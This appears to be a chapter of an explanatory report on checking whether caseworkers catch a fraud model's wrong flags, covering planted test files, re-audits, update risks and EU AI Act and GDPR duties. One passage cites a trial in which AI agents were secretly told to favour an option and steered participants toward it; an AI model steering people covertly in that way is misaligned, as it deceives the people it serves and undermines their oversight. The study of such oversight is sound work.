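Airports have planted errors for years, using software that projects stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs onto the images of real bags. Real bombs almost never turn up in hand luggage, and people who look for something rare tend to miss it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that the software gives security officers more to find, gives them feedback, and measures the share of planted threats they catch. At many airports, EU rules require an officer who falls below a minimum catch rate to retrain and pass a test before screening again. At the European airport in the study, officers caught 88% of the planted threats on average.

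The benefits office could do something similar:

1. Take closed claims whose right answer is well established, for example because the finding survived an appeal.
2. Change the names and dates, and attach a flag like those the model raises. Half of these flags should be wrong and half right.
3. Mix the files into the ordinary queue at unpredictable times.
4. Intercept each one after the caseworker's decision, before it can produce a letter or stop a payment.
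5. Tell the caseworker the right answer soon afterwards.

As in the training test, the correct flags are included to expose a caseworker who clears everything. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI systems that review research. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but he had no similar check and did not measure false alarms, so the scores don't show which system a journal should use.

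All seven errors that no system caught were omissions, where he had deleted information from a paper. The systems were AI reviewers, but people may well overlook missing information too. The office should therefore plant some files in which the flag is wrong because a payslip is missing, as well as files that contain a visible mistake.

Suppose caseworkers catch 20 of 50 planted wrong flags over a year, for an estimated catch rate of 0.40. Because 50 files is a small sample, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.28 to 0.54. At those rates, the caseworkers would miss between about 230 and 360 of the 495 wrong flags in every 10,000 claims.

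That range is wide, but it can still reveal a problem. To pass their training test, these caseworkers had to clear at least 75% of the wrong flags. If they now clear about 40% in their ordinary work, they may have forgotten what they learned, but the cause is at least as likely to be a target, a backlog or a manager who dislikes overrides. The office should check for these pressures before it arranges more training.

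It shouldn't use the same numbers to rank people. Split among three caseworkers, 50 files is about 17 each. If someone catches 7 of 17, the interval for their catch rate is 0.22 to 0.64, which could describe a poor reviewer or a fairly good one. Even with 200 planted files, the interval for the whole team would only narrow to 0.33 to 0.47.

The false override rate is harder to estimate precisely because it is small. If caseworkers wrongly clear 2 of 50 planted correct flags, the estimate is 4%, with an interval from about 1% to 13%. Reviewing the 100 files at 20 minutes each takes about 33 hours a year, which adds less than 2% to the workload.

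These figures apply to real claims only if the planted ones resemble them. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 security officers to rate 600 planted images. The officers judged that 34% contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems were far more common for loose items in a tray (65%) than for bags (8%). Officers who learn to spot flawed images may score well without getting better at finding weapons. A caseworker could likewise notice that planted claims use an old version of the form.

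Planted errors may become more important as AI agents propose larger decisions. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) suggests that AI developers disclose how often their staff override deliberately flawed proposals from agents, at least for decisions that the company reserves for people. It cites a trial in which AI agents were secretly told to favour one option, and participants chose that option 86% of the time. A company could report that a person approves every major decision, but if its staff rarely overrode the flawed proposals, that approval would mean little.

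### Re-examining real decisions

A second method is to have someone other than the original caseworker decide a random sample of closed claims again, without seeing the score or the first decision. Because these claims are real, they have no flaws that would give them away as made up.

The sample has to include both flags that caseworkers let stand and flags that they cleared. Suppose caseworkers handle 5,750 flags in a year, let 2,756 stand and clear 2,994. The auditor re-examines 100 of each and finds that 72 of the flags left standing were wrong and 1 of the cleared flags was right. Applied to the whole year, these rates imply that caseworkers left about 1,984 wrong flags in place and cleared about 2,964. They therefore caught 2,964 of 4,948 wrong flags, a catch rate of 60%. They also cleared about 30 of roughly 800 real frauds, a false override rate of 4%, though that estimate is based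 on a single file.

The 72 mistakes were among the flags that nobody had questioned. Managers who worry about fraud tend to sample only the overrides, and here they would have found one mistake in 100 and concluded that their staff were doing well.

The auditor may share the caseworkers' prejudices and confirm their mistakes. The EDPS describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to rotate auditors or limit their terms so they don't become attached to the institution they check. Independence has been a problem with VioGén. According to Eticas, researchers who helped develop the system carried out most of the studies of it, and the ministry never took up an offer of a free internal audit.

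Sampling also doesn't help people whose files aren't drawn. The EDPS recommends samples that cover different groups, and more checks where the risk is high or the system is unsure. The office could draw extra files from people with several employers, if it corrects for this when calculating overall rates. It should also reopen every wrong decision the auditor finds. If 72 of 100 flags are wrong, 72 people are owed money, and the office has good reason to look at the other 2,656.

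### What happens to the claims later

Appeals, repayments and investigations eventually reveal some errors at no extra cost. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a record of this kind for research work done by AI. For each output, a company would note whether and how a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, and any defects found and their severity. It would then report the share of outputs with defects and how long the defects took to find. The benefits office could use the same fields. The delay is especially important because a wrong flag that is an inconvenience after three days can lead to someone losing their home after eight months.

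Later outcomes give a biased picture, though. A claimant who doesn't understand the letter, or has given up, won't appeal, and the office will count that flag as correct. A fraudulent claim that a reviewer cleared may never be discovered. So successful appeals could fall because review improved or because the appeal form became more confusing.

When a decision changes what happens next, it may be impossible to tell from the outcome whether the decision was right. If police protect a woman because VioGén rated her risk as high, and nobody attacks her, the rating may have been wrong or the protection may have worked. Eticas reports that researchers who considered machine learning for VioGén saw no acceptable way to solve this problem, because a comparison group would have to go without protection. Police records also include only reported violence.

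### What measurement does to the staff

Planted files are a form of surveillance and involve deception, so caseworkers who discover them by accident will reasonably feel tricked. The office should tell everyone in advance that it plants files, why, and who sees the results, without revealing which files they are. It could report results for the team and show individual results only to the caseworker concerned. Individual figures are so uncertain that withholding them from others would lose very little information.

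People can also game the score. Caseworkers may warn each other about a planted file, and a manager whose bonus depends on the catch rate can plant errors that anyone would notice. Someone with no stake in the result should therefore choose the files. It also helps to compare the catch rate for planted errors with the rate for errors an auditor finds by re-examining real claims. If caseworkers catch 85% of the planted errors but only 50% of the real ones, the planted ones are too easy or too recognisable.

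Frequent planted errors could also teach people to distrust a very accurate model. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, warns that permanent suspicion creates unnecessary work and makes people and machine perform worse together. The risk is small at this office, where most flags are wrong and planted files make up less than 2% of the queue.

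This effort is wasted if nobody uses the results. In 2016 GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported that American airports had not sent all their planted-threat results to the national database. The causes were incompatible software and the lack of an automatic upload. The missing data limited how far the Transportation Security Administration, which runs the checkpoints, could use the results to improve training. Officials also told GAO that they did not systematically analyse test results for national trends.

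### What to report to the designers

An override corrects only one claim. If a late payroll file caused the error, the model will also flag the next employee of the same company. Herrmann distinguishes an intervention, which changes the outcome of a particular case, from a reconfiguration, which changes the system. He argues that if people repeatedly have to make the same intervention, the organisation should reconfigure or replace the system.

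His example is a factory where an AI system warns that a pump is about to fail. The operator can ignore the warning, keep a spare ready, and see how long the pump lasts. She can also raise the warning threshold and check whether the system would still have given its earlier correct warnings. A caseworker who suspects that late payroll files cause wrong flags could ask for the same check. The office would take last year's closed claims, remove the flags on employees of late-filing companies, and count how many real frauds it would have missed.

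To act on an override, the supplier needs more than the fact that it happened. A useful report contains:

- the model's version, the date, the score and the facts shown with the flag
- the caseworker's decision, and the record that showed the flag was wrong
- the suspected cause, marked as a guess if it is one
- whether other claims may have the same problem
- what the claimant had already lost when the office found the error.

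Most of this can come from the software and the written reason that caseworkers give for every decision, so the report should take a minute or two. It should leave out the claimant's name and any other detail the supplier doesn't need.

An incident report covers a more serious problem, such as a fault that stopped payments to 40 people. It also needs to state when the fault began, how many people it affected, what the office has done to contain it, and how to reproduce it. AECL could reproduce the Therac-25's fault only after the hospital physicist in Tyler explained how fast to type. An engineer can do much more with three claims and the order in which the payroll files arrived than with the statement "The model is unfair to farm workers", even if that statement is true.

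*Beyond accuracy: what AI assurance needs to establish in public services* (2026) recommends that providers and public bodies record who justifies an assessment of a system, who can scrutinise it, and what triggers action. The office's contract could name an engineer at the supplier who must reply to an incident report within five working days and to a group of similar override reports within a month. The engineer would say whether the supplier has fixed the problem, will fix it by a certain date, can't reproduce it, or won't fix it for a stated reason. Three reports of the same kind in a month might trigger a joint investigation. If the supplier doesn't reply, the office's director should have the power to switch off the affected flags.

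Sending these data back is risky, as it is with careless approvals of an agent's work. If the supplier retrained the model on the flags that caseworkers let stand, the model would learn to repeat its own mistakes, because 72% of those flags were wrong in the re-examined sample. The re-examined files are much better training material, but there are far fewer of them, and the office must keep some for testing.

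### Updates that improve the model and worsen the decisions

The office's decisions can get worse even if the supplier acts on the reports and produces a more accurate model. An update that reduces errors overall can introduce new ones where people have learned not to check. Bansal and colleagues, who built the game with the AI adviser Marvin, studied this in another 2019 paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. In their experiments, such updates made the AI more accurate but lowered the joint performance of people and AI.

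An invented case shows how. Out of 1,000 claims, 200 come from people with several employers, where caseworkers know the model is weak. They check only those 200, and as before they correct 60% of wrong outputs and spoil 3% of right ones. The new version is much better on these claims, but makes 40 new errors among 100 seasonal farm workers:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Model's errors | 100 | 80 |
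| Errors among the 200 claims that caseworkers check | 80 | 20 |
| Errors among the other 800 | 20 | 60 |
| Errors left after review | 56 | 73 |

The model has improved by a fifth, but the office makes 17 more wrong decisions because nobody told the caseworkers about the model's new weakness. If the supplier had announced it and caseworkers had also checked the 100 farm workers' cases, the office would have made about 51 errors, fewer than before the update.

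Bansal and colleagues propose measuring how compatible an update is with users' experience by calculating the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Here the old version got 900 claims right. If the 40 errors are the only new ones, the new version gets 860 of those claims right, or 96%. The decisions got worse despite this reassuring score, so the office should ask for the list of newly wrong claims and look for a group that stands out.

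They also tested ordinary retraining on data about reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk, and found that it did not reliably produce compatible updates. They then changed the training procedure so that it penalised new errors more heavily. This lets a designer choose between a more accurate update and a more compatible one, and often the update could be made much more compatible with little loss of accuracy. An office might still prefer the more accurate version if it has time to retrain its caseworkers. The game was also simplified, and people with their own knowledge of the claims might notice new errors sooner than its players did.

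The 30 days' notice in the contract gives the office time to run the old and new versions on the same closed claims. The office can then briefly tell caseworkers which errors have become rarer, which are new, and which record to check for the new ones. For the first few weeks, the office should plant files that contain the new errors and re-examine more decisions. If the results are bad, it can go back to the old version.

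### Bringing the people who build and use the model together

Reports and announcements carry only what somebody thought to write down. The staff who typed 1 January into a blank field would never have filed a report about it, because to them it was simply how the form worked. An engineer who sat beside them for a morning might have noticed. There are several ways to arrange this kind of contact:

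| Arrangement | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's engineers spend time in the office | Seeing habits that nobody reports | Expensive, and the knowledge leaves with them |
| Caseworkers join the design team | Catching false assumptions before launch | One person's experience may be unusual, and it dates |
| A standing joint group meets regularly | Patterns in reports, updates, disputes about what counts as an error | Can become a meeting without the power to change anything |
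| One named person understands both the model and the work | Quick answers to everyday questions | Everything stops when that person is ill or resigns |

Thomas Herrmann, who studies work and technology at the University of Bochum, argues that keeping a human in the loop isn't enough. In *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026), he develops "keeping the organization in the loop", an idea from his 2023 work with Sabine Pfeiffer. Under this approach, specialists interpret the AI's output together, adapt how they work, and refine the rules for improving the system. He derives ten patterns for doing this from two case studies, with predictive maintenance as the example. He also points out that a management rule takes effect only as far as it becomes part of everyday practice, which depends decisively on informal conversation. A formal joint group may therefore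 matter less than whether caseworkers feel free to phone the engineers.

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, goes further and argues that the quality of oversight depends on relationships among the professionals who use a system, between them and its developers, and between them and the people their decisions affect. The first kind is easy to overlook, but a caseworker who sees a confident score may stop asking a colleague, and over time both lose the knowledge that such conversations produce. On the second, Banks notes that advocates of user-centred design want developers to study workplaces and interactions as well as consult individual experts. That favours sending engineers to the caseworkers' office over lending a caseworker to the supplier.

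None of the four arrangements in the table includes claimants, who belong to the third of her relationships. Claimants know things that neither side does, such as which question on the form people often misread. Eticas criticises VioGén because nobody had consulted the women the system assesses or the groups that represent them. The office could invite a claimants' adviser to the joint group, or ask people who won an appeal what the caseworker had missed.

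Real organisations seem to fall short of this. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose employers used AI in their core business. Ten described departments that worked in isolation or communicated badly, and ten said they had to have blind faith that outside companies followed the rules. Only three mentioned an AI council or steering committee. The researchers found the participants through their own professional networks, so these numbers don't show how common the problems are elsewhere.

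There is little evidence that joint working improves decisions. Herrmann offers his patterns as variations, not as best practices, and Banks's essay is a theoretical argument. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of tools and procedures for running AI responsibly and found that these rarely connect the monitoring of a model, the people accountable for it and the evidence of compliance in a closed loop. Many of the studies proposed a design or a prototype, and fewer tested one in realistic use. None of this work compares the number of wrong decisions under the four arrangements, so the strengths and weaknesses in the table are reasoned guesses.

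An office with only three caseworkers could name one of them as the contact for the model, give her half a day a week for it, and train a deputy. At a quarterly meeting, she would review the override reports, the planted-error results and the list of unanswered questions with the supplier's engineer and her counterparts from other offices that use the same model.

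## Dividing legal duties and blame between designer and deployer

Most of what the benefits office has done so far depends on its own choices and on the terms it could get into the contract. The law sets a minimum for suppliers and offices that would rather do less, and it helps determine who is held responsible when a wrong flag stops someone's payments.

Suppose the office is in an EU country. The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which include some systems that control access to essential public services, according to the overview in the European Commission's *AI Act*. Annex III of the Act names systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits, so a model whose flags stop payments should count. The exemption for fraud detection, which a supplier may cite, is in the entry on credit scoring, not the one on benefits. Using flags only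 to queue claims for investigation probably wouldn't change the classification, because the exemption for preparatory tasks does not cover systems that profile people.

### The 2026 change of dates

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as the fraud model, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Its stated reasons are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

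The office may have to wait even longer, because the high-risk duties don't apply straight away if the supplier first sold the model before 2 December 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design. The cutoff applies to the first unit of that type and model to reach the market, so an office that buys an old product in 2028 may be in the same position. Because public authorities use the model, the supplier and the office must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It is unclear whether a routine retraining, like the one in March, would count as a significant change and bring the date forward.

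Until then, an office that wants error rates or notice of updates needs a contract that requires them.

### Article 4: AI literacy

Article 4 of the EU AI Act covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones, and has applied since February 2025. It originally required suppliers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since the Omnibus, they have had to take measures to help staff develop AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The European Parliament and Council say they relaxed the duty because it was a burden, particularly for smaller companies.

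The benefits office loses little from the change to Article 4, because general courses on AI have not reliably helped reviewers to recognise wrong outputs, and Article 26 has a stricter rule on training for high-risk systems. The change matters more to organisations whose systems are not classed as high-risk, because Article 4 was the Act's main reason for them to train anyone.

### Article 13: instructions for use

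The supplier must provide instructions that are complete, correct and comprehensible to the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires these instructions to state the model's intended purpose, its accuracy and how the supplier measured it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. They must also help the office interpret the output and describe the measures for human oversight. Good instructions would therefore warn about incomplete payroll files and explain what a score of 80 means.

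Some rows of the knowledge list could still be blank. The supplier must give results for particular groups and information about its training data only "when appropriate". It must describe changes to the model that it had planned by the time of its initial assessment, but Article 13 doesn't mention advance notice of other updates.

It also does not expressly require suppliers to say what they trained the model to predict. A supplier could truthfully give the intended purpose as "detecting benefit fraud" without mentioning that the model learned from investigators' verdicts. The clause on training data might cover this, but an office would do better to ask the supplier directly.

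Article 13 also stops at the deployer. A supplier can send excellent instructions to the procurement department, where no caseworker ever sees them.

### Article 14: design for human oversight

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the supplier to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The supplier can build in the necessary measures or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The supplier must enable reviewers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

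This division of duties covers two of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight, knowledge and power, much better than the other two, self-control and intentions. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, with exceptions for police and border control, so the benefits office can choose whether to have a second reviewer.

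Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and they believe it is the first cognitive bias named in any EU law. The Act expressly requires only the supplier to make reviewers aware of it, although the deployer controls many of its causes, such as workload, training and the working environment. The fraud model's supplier could put a warning on every screen and still have no influence over a manager who expects 20 reviews a day.

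They argue that the deployer must share the duty to the extent that it controls the causes, because Article 26 requires trained and supported reviewers. That reading is plausible, but Article 26 never mentions automation bias. They also fear that suppliers will treat the duty as merely a duty to notify, which one sentence in a manual could satisfy. They read Article 14 as demanding measures that work, because it requires oversight to be effective.

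Suppliers might also design screens that encourage too many overrides. This could protect them from accusations of automation bias, while wrong overrides would harm the deployer and the people affected. Extra overrides do the most harm when the system is accurate.

The duty will be hard to enforce. Suppose a claimant proves that a caseworker let a wrong flag stand. The cause might have been automation bias, a missing payslip or an understandable mistake, and a single decision rarely shows which. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine the training materials and the time stamps on decisions. The office's planted-error results would help the experts see how the team usually works, because they cover many decisions, but they wouldn't show why a caseworker accepted a particular flag.

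Sometimes the designer and deployer disagree about which decisions are right. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose supplier considers it fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's and the selection fails the supplier's test. The employer may still judge it fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed percentage. A court would struggle to decide whether a reviewer who accepted that selection had been biased towards the machine.

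### Article 25: when the office becomes the provider

A deployer takes on the supplier's legal duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the current rules. Suppose the benefits office buys a general-purpose chatbot to draft letters, and a manager starts asking it which claims look fraudulent. The office could then need a quality management system, technical documentation and a formal assessment of the system's compliance with the Act.

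Retraining the fraud model on the office's own claims might have the same result. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* gives the legal definition of a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Choosing a threshold within the range the instructions allow probably doesn't qualify. The office should get the supplier's written view before it makes any larger change.

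The Omnibus spelled out what the original provider owes a deployer that becomes a provider, including technical documentation, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes", which is close to an error profile. But the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. If the chatbot's terms include a sentence to that effect, the office could take on a provider's duties while knowing very little of what the designer knows.

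If the fraud product contains another company's language model, Article 25 requires that company and the product's supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the supplier needs. Since the Omnibus, breaches of these duties to cooperate can lead to fines. But the information goes to the supplier, so the office still depends on the instructions and the contract to get it.

### Articles 26 and 27: the office's own duties

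The office must follow the supplier's instructions. The text in the European Commission's *Article 26* also imposes these duties:

- *Reviewers.* They need the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as support. A caseworker who needs permission to clear a flag arguably lacks the authority.
- *Input data.* The office must ensure that data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative. Running the model before the late payroll files arrive could breach this.
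- *Monitoring.* The office must watch how the model performs. If it has reason to think that normal use creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the supplier and the authorities and suspend use.
- *Serious incidents.* It must immediately inform the supplier, and then the authorities. These incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a fault that stopped payments to one ethnic group could qualify.
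- *Logs.* It must keep those it controls for at least six months. That is too short for this office, where a wrong flag can take eight months to come to light.
- *Registration and notice.* As a public authority, it may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database. It must also tell claimants that it uses the system in decisions about them.

Article 26 leaves the office free to organise its own staff. It sets no minimum time per claim and no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so an inspector who objected to a target of 20 reviews a day would have to argue that it deprives caseworkers of "the necessary support".

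Article 27 requires a public body to assess the model's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The office would describe how and how often it will use the model, which groups the model may harm and in what way, how people will oversee it, and what happens when something goes wrong, including how claimants can complain. The office must send the results to the market surveillance authority and update them when circumstances change. The Omnibus lets the office refer to an existing data protection assessment instead of repeating its contents.

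The assessment is the natural place for the office to cover its foster carers, seasonal workers and winter heating grant. But the office only has to describe its oversight, not show that caseworkers catch errors, and the authority doesn't have to approve the assessment before the office starts using the system.

### Decisions made solely by a machine

The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, covers decisions based solely on automated processing, with no person really involved. It generally prohibits such decisions when they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, such as stopping their benefits. It makes exceptions for explicit consent, for contracts that require such decisions, and for laws that authorise them with suitable safeguards. Under the consent and contract exceptions,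 the person affected can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

An organisation can therefore avoid Article 22 by adding a reviewer, so it has an incentive to add one who does very little. Europe's data protection authorities say in their guidance that the review must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

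SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that banks used when deciding on loans. It argued that the rule on automated decisions did not cover it, because the banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. In this case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

The court reasoned in part that if only the bank counted as the decision-maker, an applicant would have to ask the bank how the score worked, which the bank generally didn't know. The agency that did know would have no duty to explain it.

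It is not settled how far the judgment applies beyond credit scores. But it suggests that the benefits office can't rely on having a caseworker's name on the file, and that the rate at which caseworkers accept the model's output could become evidence that they draw strongly on it. Polish advisers changed 0.58% of profiles, which looks very much like drawing strongly on a score. A high acceptance rate is weaker evidence where the model is nearly always right.

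The UK has moved away from the EU's general prohibition. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with rules under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling. Organisations can make more solely automated decisions than before, provided they inform people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as the health records in a disability claim.

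A caseworker who has two minutes to review a name and a score might fail both tests. The office would then need an exception to the prohibition in the EU, while in the UK it would mainly need to provide the safeguards, unless the decision used sensitive data. The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but these were still under negotiation when the AI Omnibus came into force, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

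### The person who takes the blame

M. C. Elish developed the idea of the moral crumple zone from cases such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. She argued that public accounts of both focused on the operators' mistakes and paid less attention to the systems that had confused them.

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. An employee sat behind the wheel, ready to take over. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes without needing her to intervene. Its software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept misclassifying the pedestrian, because Uber had not programmed it to recognise people crossing the road outside a marked crossing. The software first warned the employee 0.2 seconds before the impact,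 about as long as a person takes to react.

She was looking down at the time, allegedly at her phone, so she wasn't simply a scapegoat. But Uber had designed a job that required constant attention and gave her nothing to do, the arrangement Bainbridge had warned about 35 years earlier. Prosecutors charged the employee and not the company. Chiodo and colleagues write that the law failed to hold Uber accountable in any way. That goes too far, since Uber settled with members of the victim's family.

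Failures of human oversight can be sorted into five groups: the machine, the workflow, the interface between person and machine, the person, and outside pressures. The Uber case involved all five. An investigation that begins with the person named in the file is likely to consider only that person's role.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green thinks oversight rules can make matters worse. In his 2022 article, he examined 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency can buy a doubtful model, promise that a caseworker will check it, and avoid the question of whether to use the model at all.

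Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Article 27 is a partial solution because it requires the office to write things down in advance, but it doesn't require evidence or approval. The benefits office could voluntarily supply much of the evidence by publishing the results of its silent run and its caseworkers' test scores, but nobody can measure the catch rate under real working conditions before the model is live. A time-limited approval that the office could renew only with planted-error results would therefore work better than a single decision at the start. A small office might not have the resources for this work, but an office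 that can't check whether its reviewers catch errors has little basis for relying on them.

Defenders of human decision-makers can reasonably reply that even a reviewer who misses many errors gives the claimant somebody to question. A named official can explain the decision, listen to an objection and change the result, and a tribunal can ask that official what evidence they looked at. If the claimant is told only that "the system" found fraud, they may not know what to dispute. Article 86 of the AI Act supports such challenges by giving people the right to have the deployer explain the AI system's role in certain decisions.

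This is a strong argument for having a person who can hear a challenge, but it doesn't justify blaming that person for the model's errors. A caseworker can answer for which records she checked, while the office answers for her workload and the choice of model, and the supplier answers for the instructions. The person who hears the challenge also doesn't have to be the one who reviewed the flag. An appeals officer with time and full access to the file would often be better at it.

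### Three forms of human involvement

"Human in the loop" can describe very different jobs, and Chiodo and colleagues try to distinguish them mathematically. They use the idea of an *oracle machine*, a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source and carry on with the answer. Here the source is a person. A question is a "real query" only if the answer can affect which outputs are possible. The power to stop the machine doesn't count. They describe three forms:

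- *Trivial monitoring.* The machine asks no real queries, and the person can only let it finish or halt it. An example is a supervisor who can switch off the fraud model but can't change a flag.
- *Endpoint action.* The machine asks one real query at the end, and the answer becomes the output. A caseworker might choose between continuing a payment, reducing it and stopping it.
- *Involved interaction.* The machine asks several real queries, perhaps with no fixed limit. The model might ask whether the payroll file is complete, recalculate, and then ask whether two employers are the same company.

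Chiodo and colleagues argue that trivial monitoring can't satisfy laws that require "meaningful" or "effective" oversight, and that the law should encourage involved interaction. They think SCHUFA's scores fed an endpoint action that had reverted to trivial monitoring, and that more interaction could have prevented this by breaking the automation bias, but they don't test that claim. Experience with AI agents suggests that people may answer a long series of questions as carelessly as they approve a single output, and Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue and bias can build up.

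The formal categories also don't measure how well a claimant is protected. One example given of trivial monitoring is a driver who can only accept or reject a single suggested route. A caseworker who can only accept or reject a flag seems to be in the same position, yet she can keep an honest person's payments going just by rejecting the flag. Human limits matter too, because twenty yes-or-no questions are mathematically equivalent to one choice from 1,048,576 options, but a person can realistically only answer the questions.

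They find a trade-off between explaining a system and attributing responsibility. With an endpoint action, it is easy to see what the person did, but everything before it may be opaque. Each additional query to the person reveals something about what the machine is doing, which makes the process easier to explain. But each query also mixes the person's answers with the machine's calculations, until nobody can tell which answer or calculation caused the mistake.

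Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable. It may be less severe for a simple fraud model, because the office could save every answer, rerun the claim with one answer changed, and see whether the flag disappears. That would be much harder with an agent that takes a different path each time. An endpoint action also clearly shows who approved the output, which can mislead because that person may not have been at fault. A moral crumple zone requires an approver who is easy to identify in this way.

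### Who pays

The EU has no liability law specifically for AI, since the Commission withdrew its proposal for one in 2025. The EU's new product liability rules treat software as a product and cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They compensate for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so they won't help someone whose only loss is several months of benefits. That person will usually have to pursue the office through an appeal or a claim under national law.

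Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts could use principles similar to those in British asbestos cases to divide liability when people and machines make decisions together and nobody can tell whose contribution caused the harm. In the asbestos cases, workers had developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, after several employers exposed them to asbestos, and no one could prove which exposure had caused the cancer. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused.

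Proportional liability is hard on the victim, who has to pursue every party and loses the share of any that has gone bankrupt. The UK Parliament changed the rule for mesothelioma within months, so that a victim could recover the full amount from any one responsible employer, which could then seek contributions from the others. That rule would work better in the benefits office example. The claimant would recover everything from the office, which made the decision, and the office would recover the supplier's share under their contract. Neither the office nor the supplier could deduct the money from the caseworker's wages unless she had acted dishonestly or with gross carelessness.

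The table assigns each kind of knowledge to the party best placed to use it. Where the law requires less, the office has to rely on its contract or its own rules.

| Knowledge | Who should hold it | Who should supply it | Who should act on it | Main legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the model predicts, and from what data | Supplier | Supplier, to the office | Office, when it decides whether to buy | Article 13, in part |
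| Error profile | Supplier and office | Supplier from its tests, office from its silent run | Caseworkers, when they check flags | Articles 13 and 14 |
| What a score means | Supplier and caseworkers | Supplier, through the office's training | Caseworkers | Articles 13 and 14 |
| Unplanned updates | Supplier | Supplier, before the change | Office, which retests and retrains | Mostly the contract |
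| The underlying language model's limits | Its developer and the supplier | Developer, to the supplier | Supplier, in its design and instructions | Article 25 |
| Local rules, unusual groups and late files | Office | Caseworkers, to managers and the supplier | Office in its data, supplier in its design | Articles 26 and 27 |
| Workload, targets and authority to override | Managers | Managers, to an independent auditor | Managers | Article 26 |
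| Catch rate and false override rate | Office | Auditor, to the director and the public | Director, who can restrict or drop the model | None that is explicit |
| Serious incidents | Office and supplier | Office, to the supplier and then the authorities | Supplier repairs, office suspends use if necessary | Article 26 |
| Facts of the claim | Claimant and caseworker | Claimant, employer and original records | Caseworker, and later the appeals officer | National benefits law; GDPR Article 22 for automated decisions |
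| Reasons for the decision | Caseworker | Office, to the claimant | Claimant, who can contest them | Article 86 and national law |
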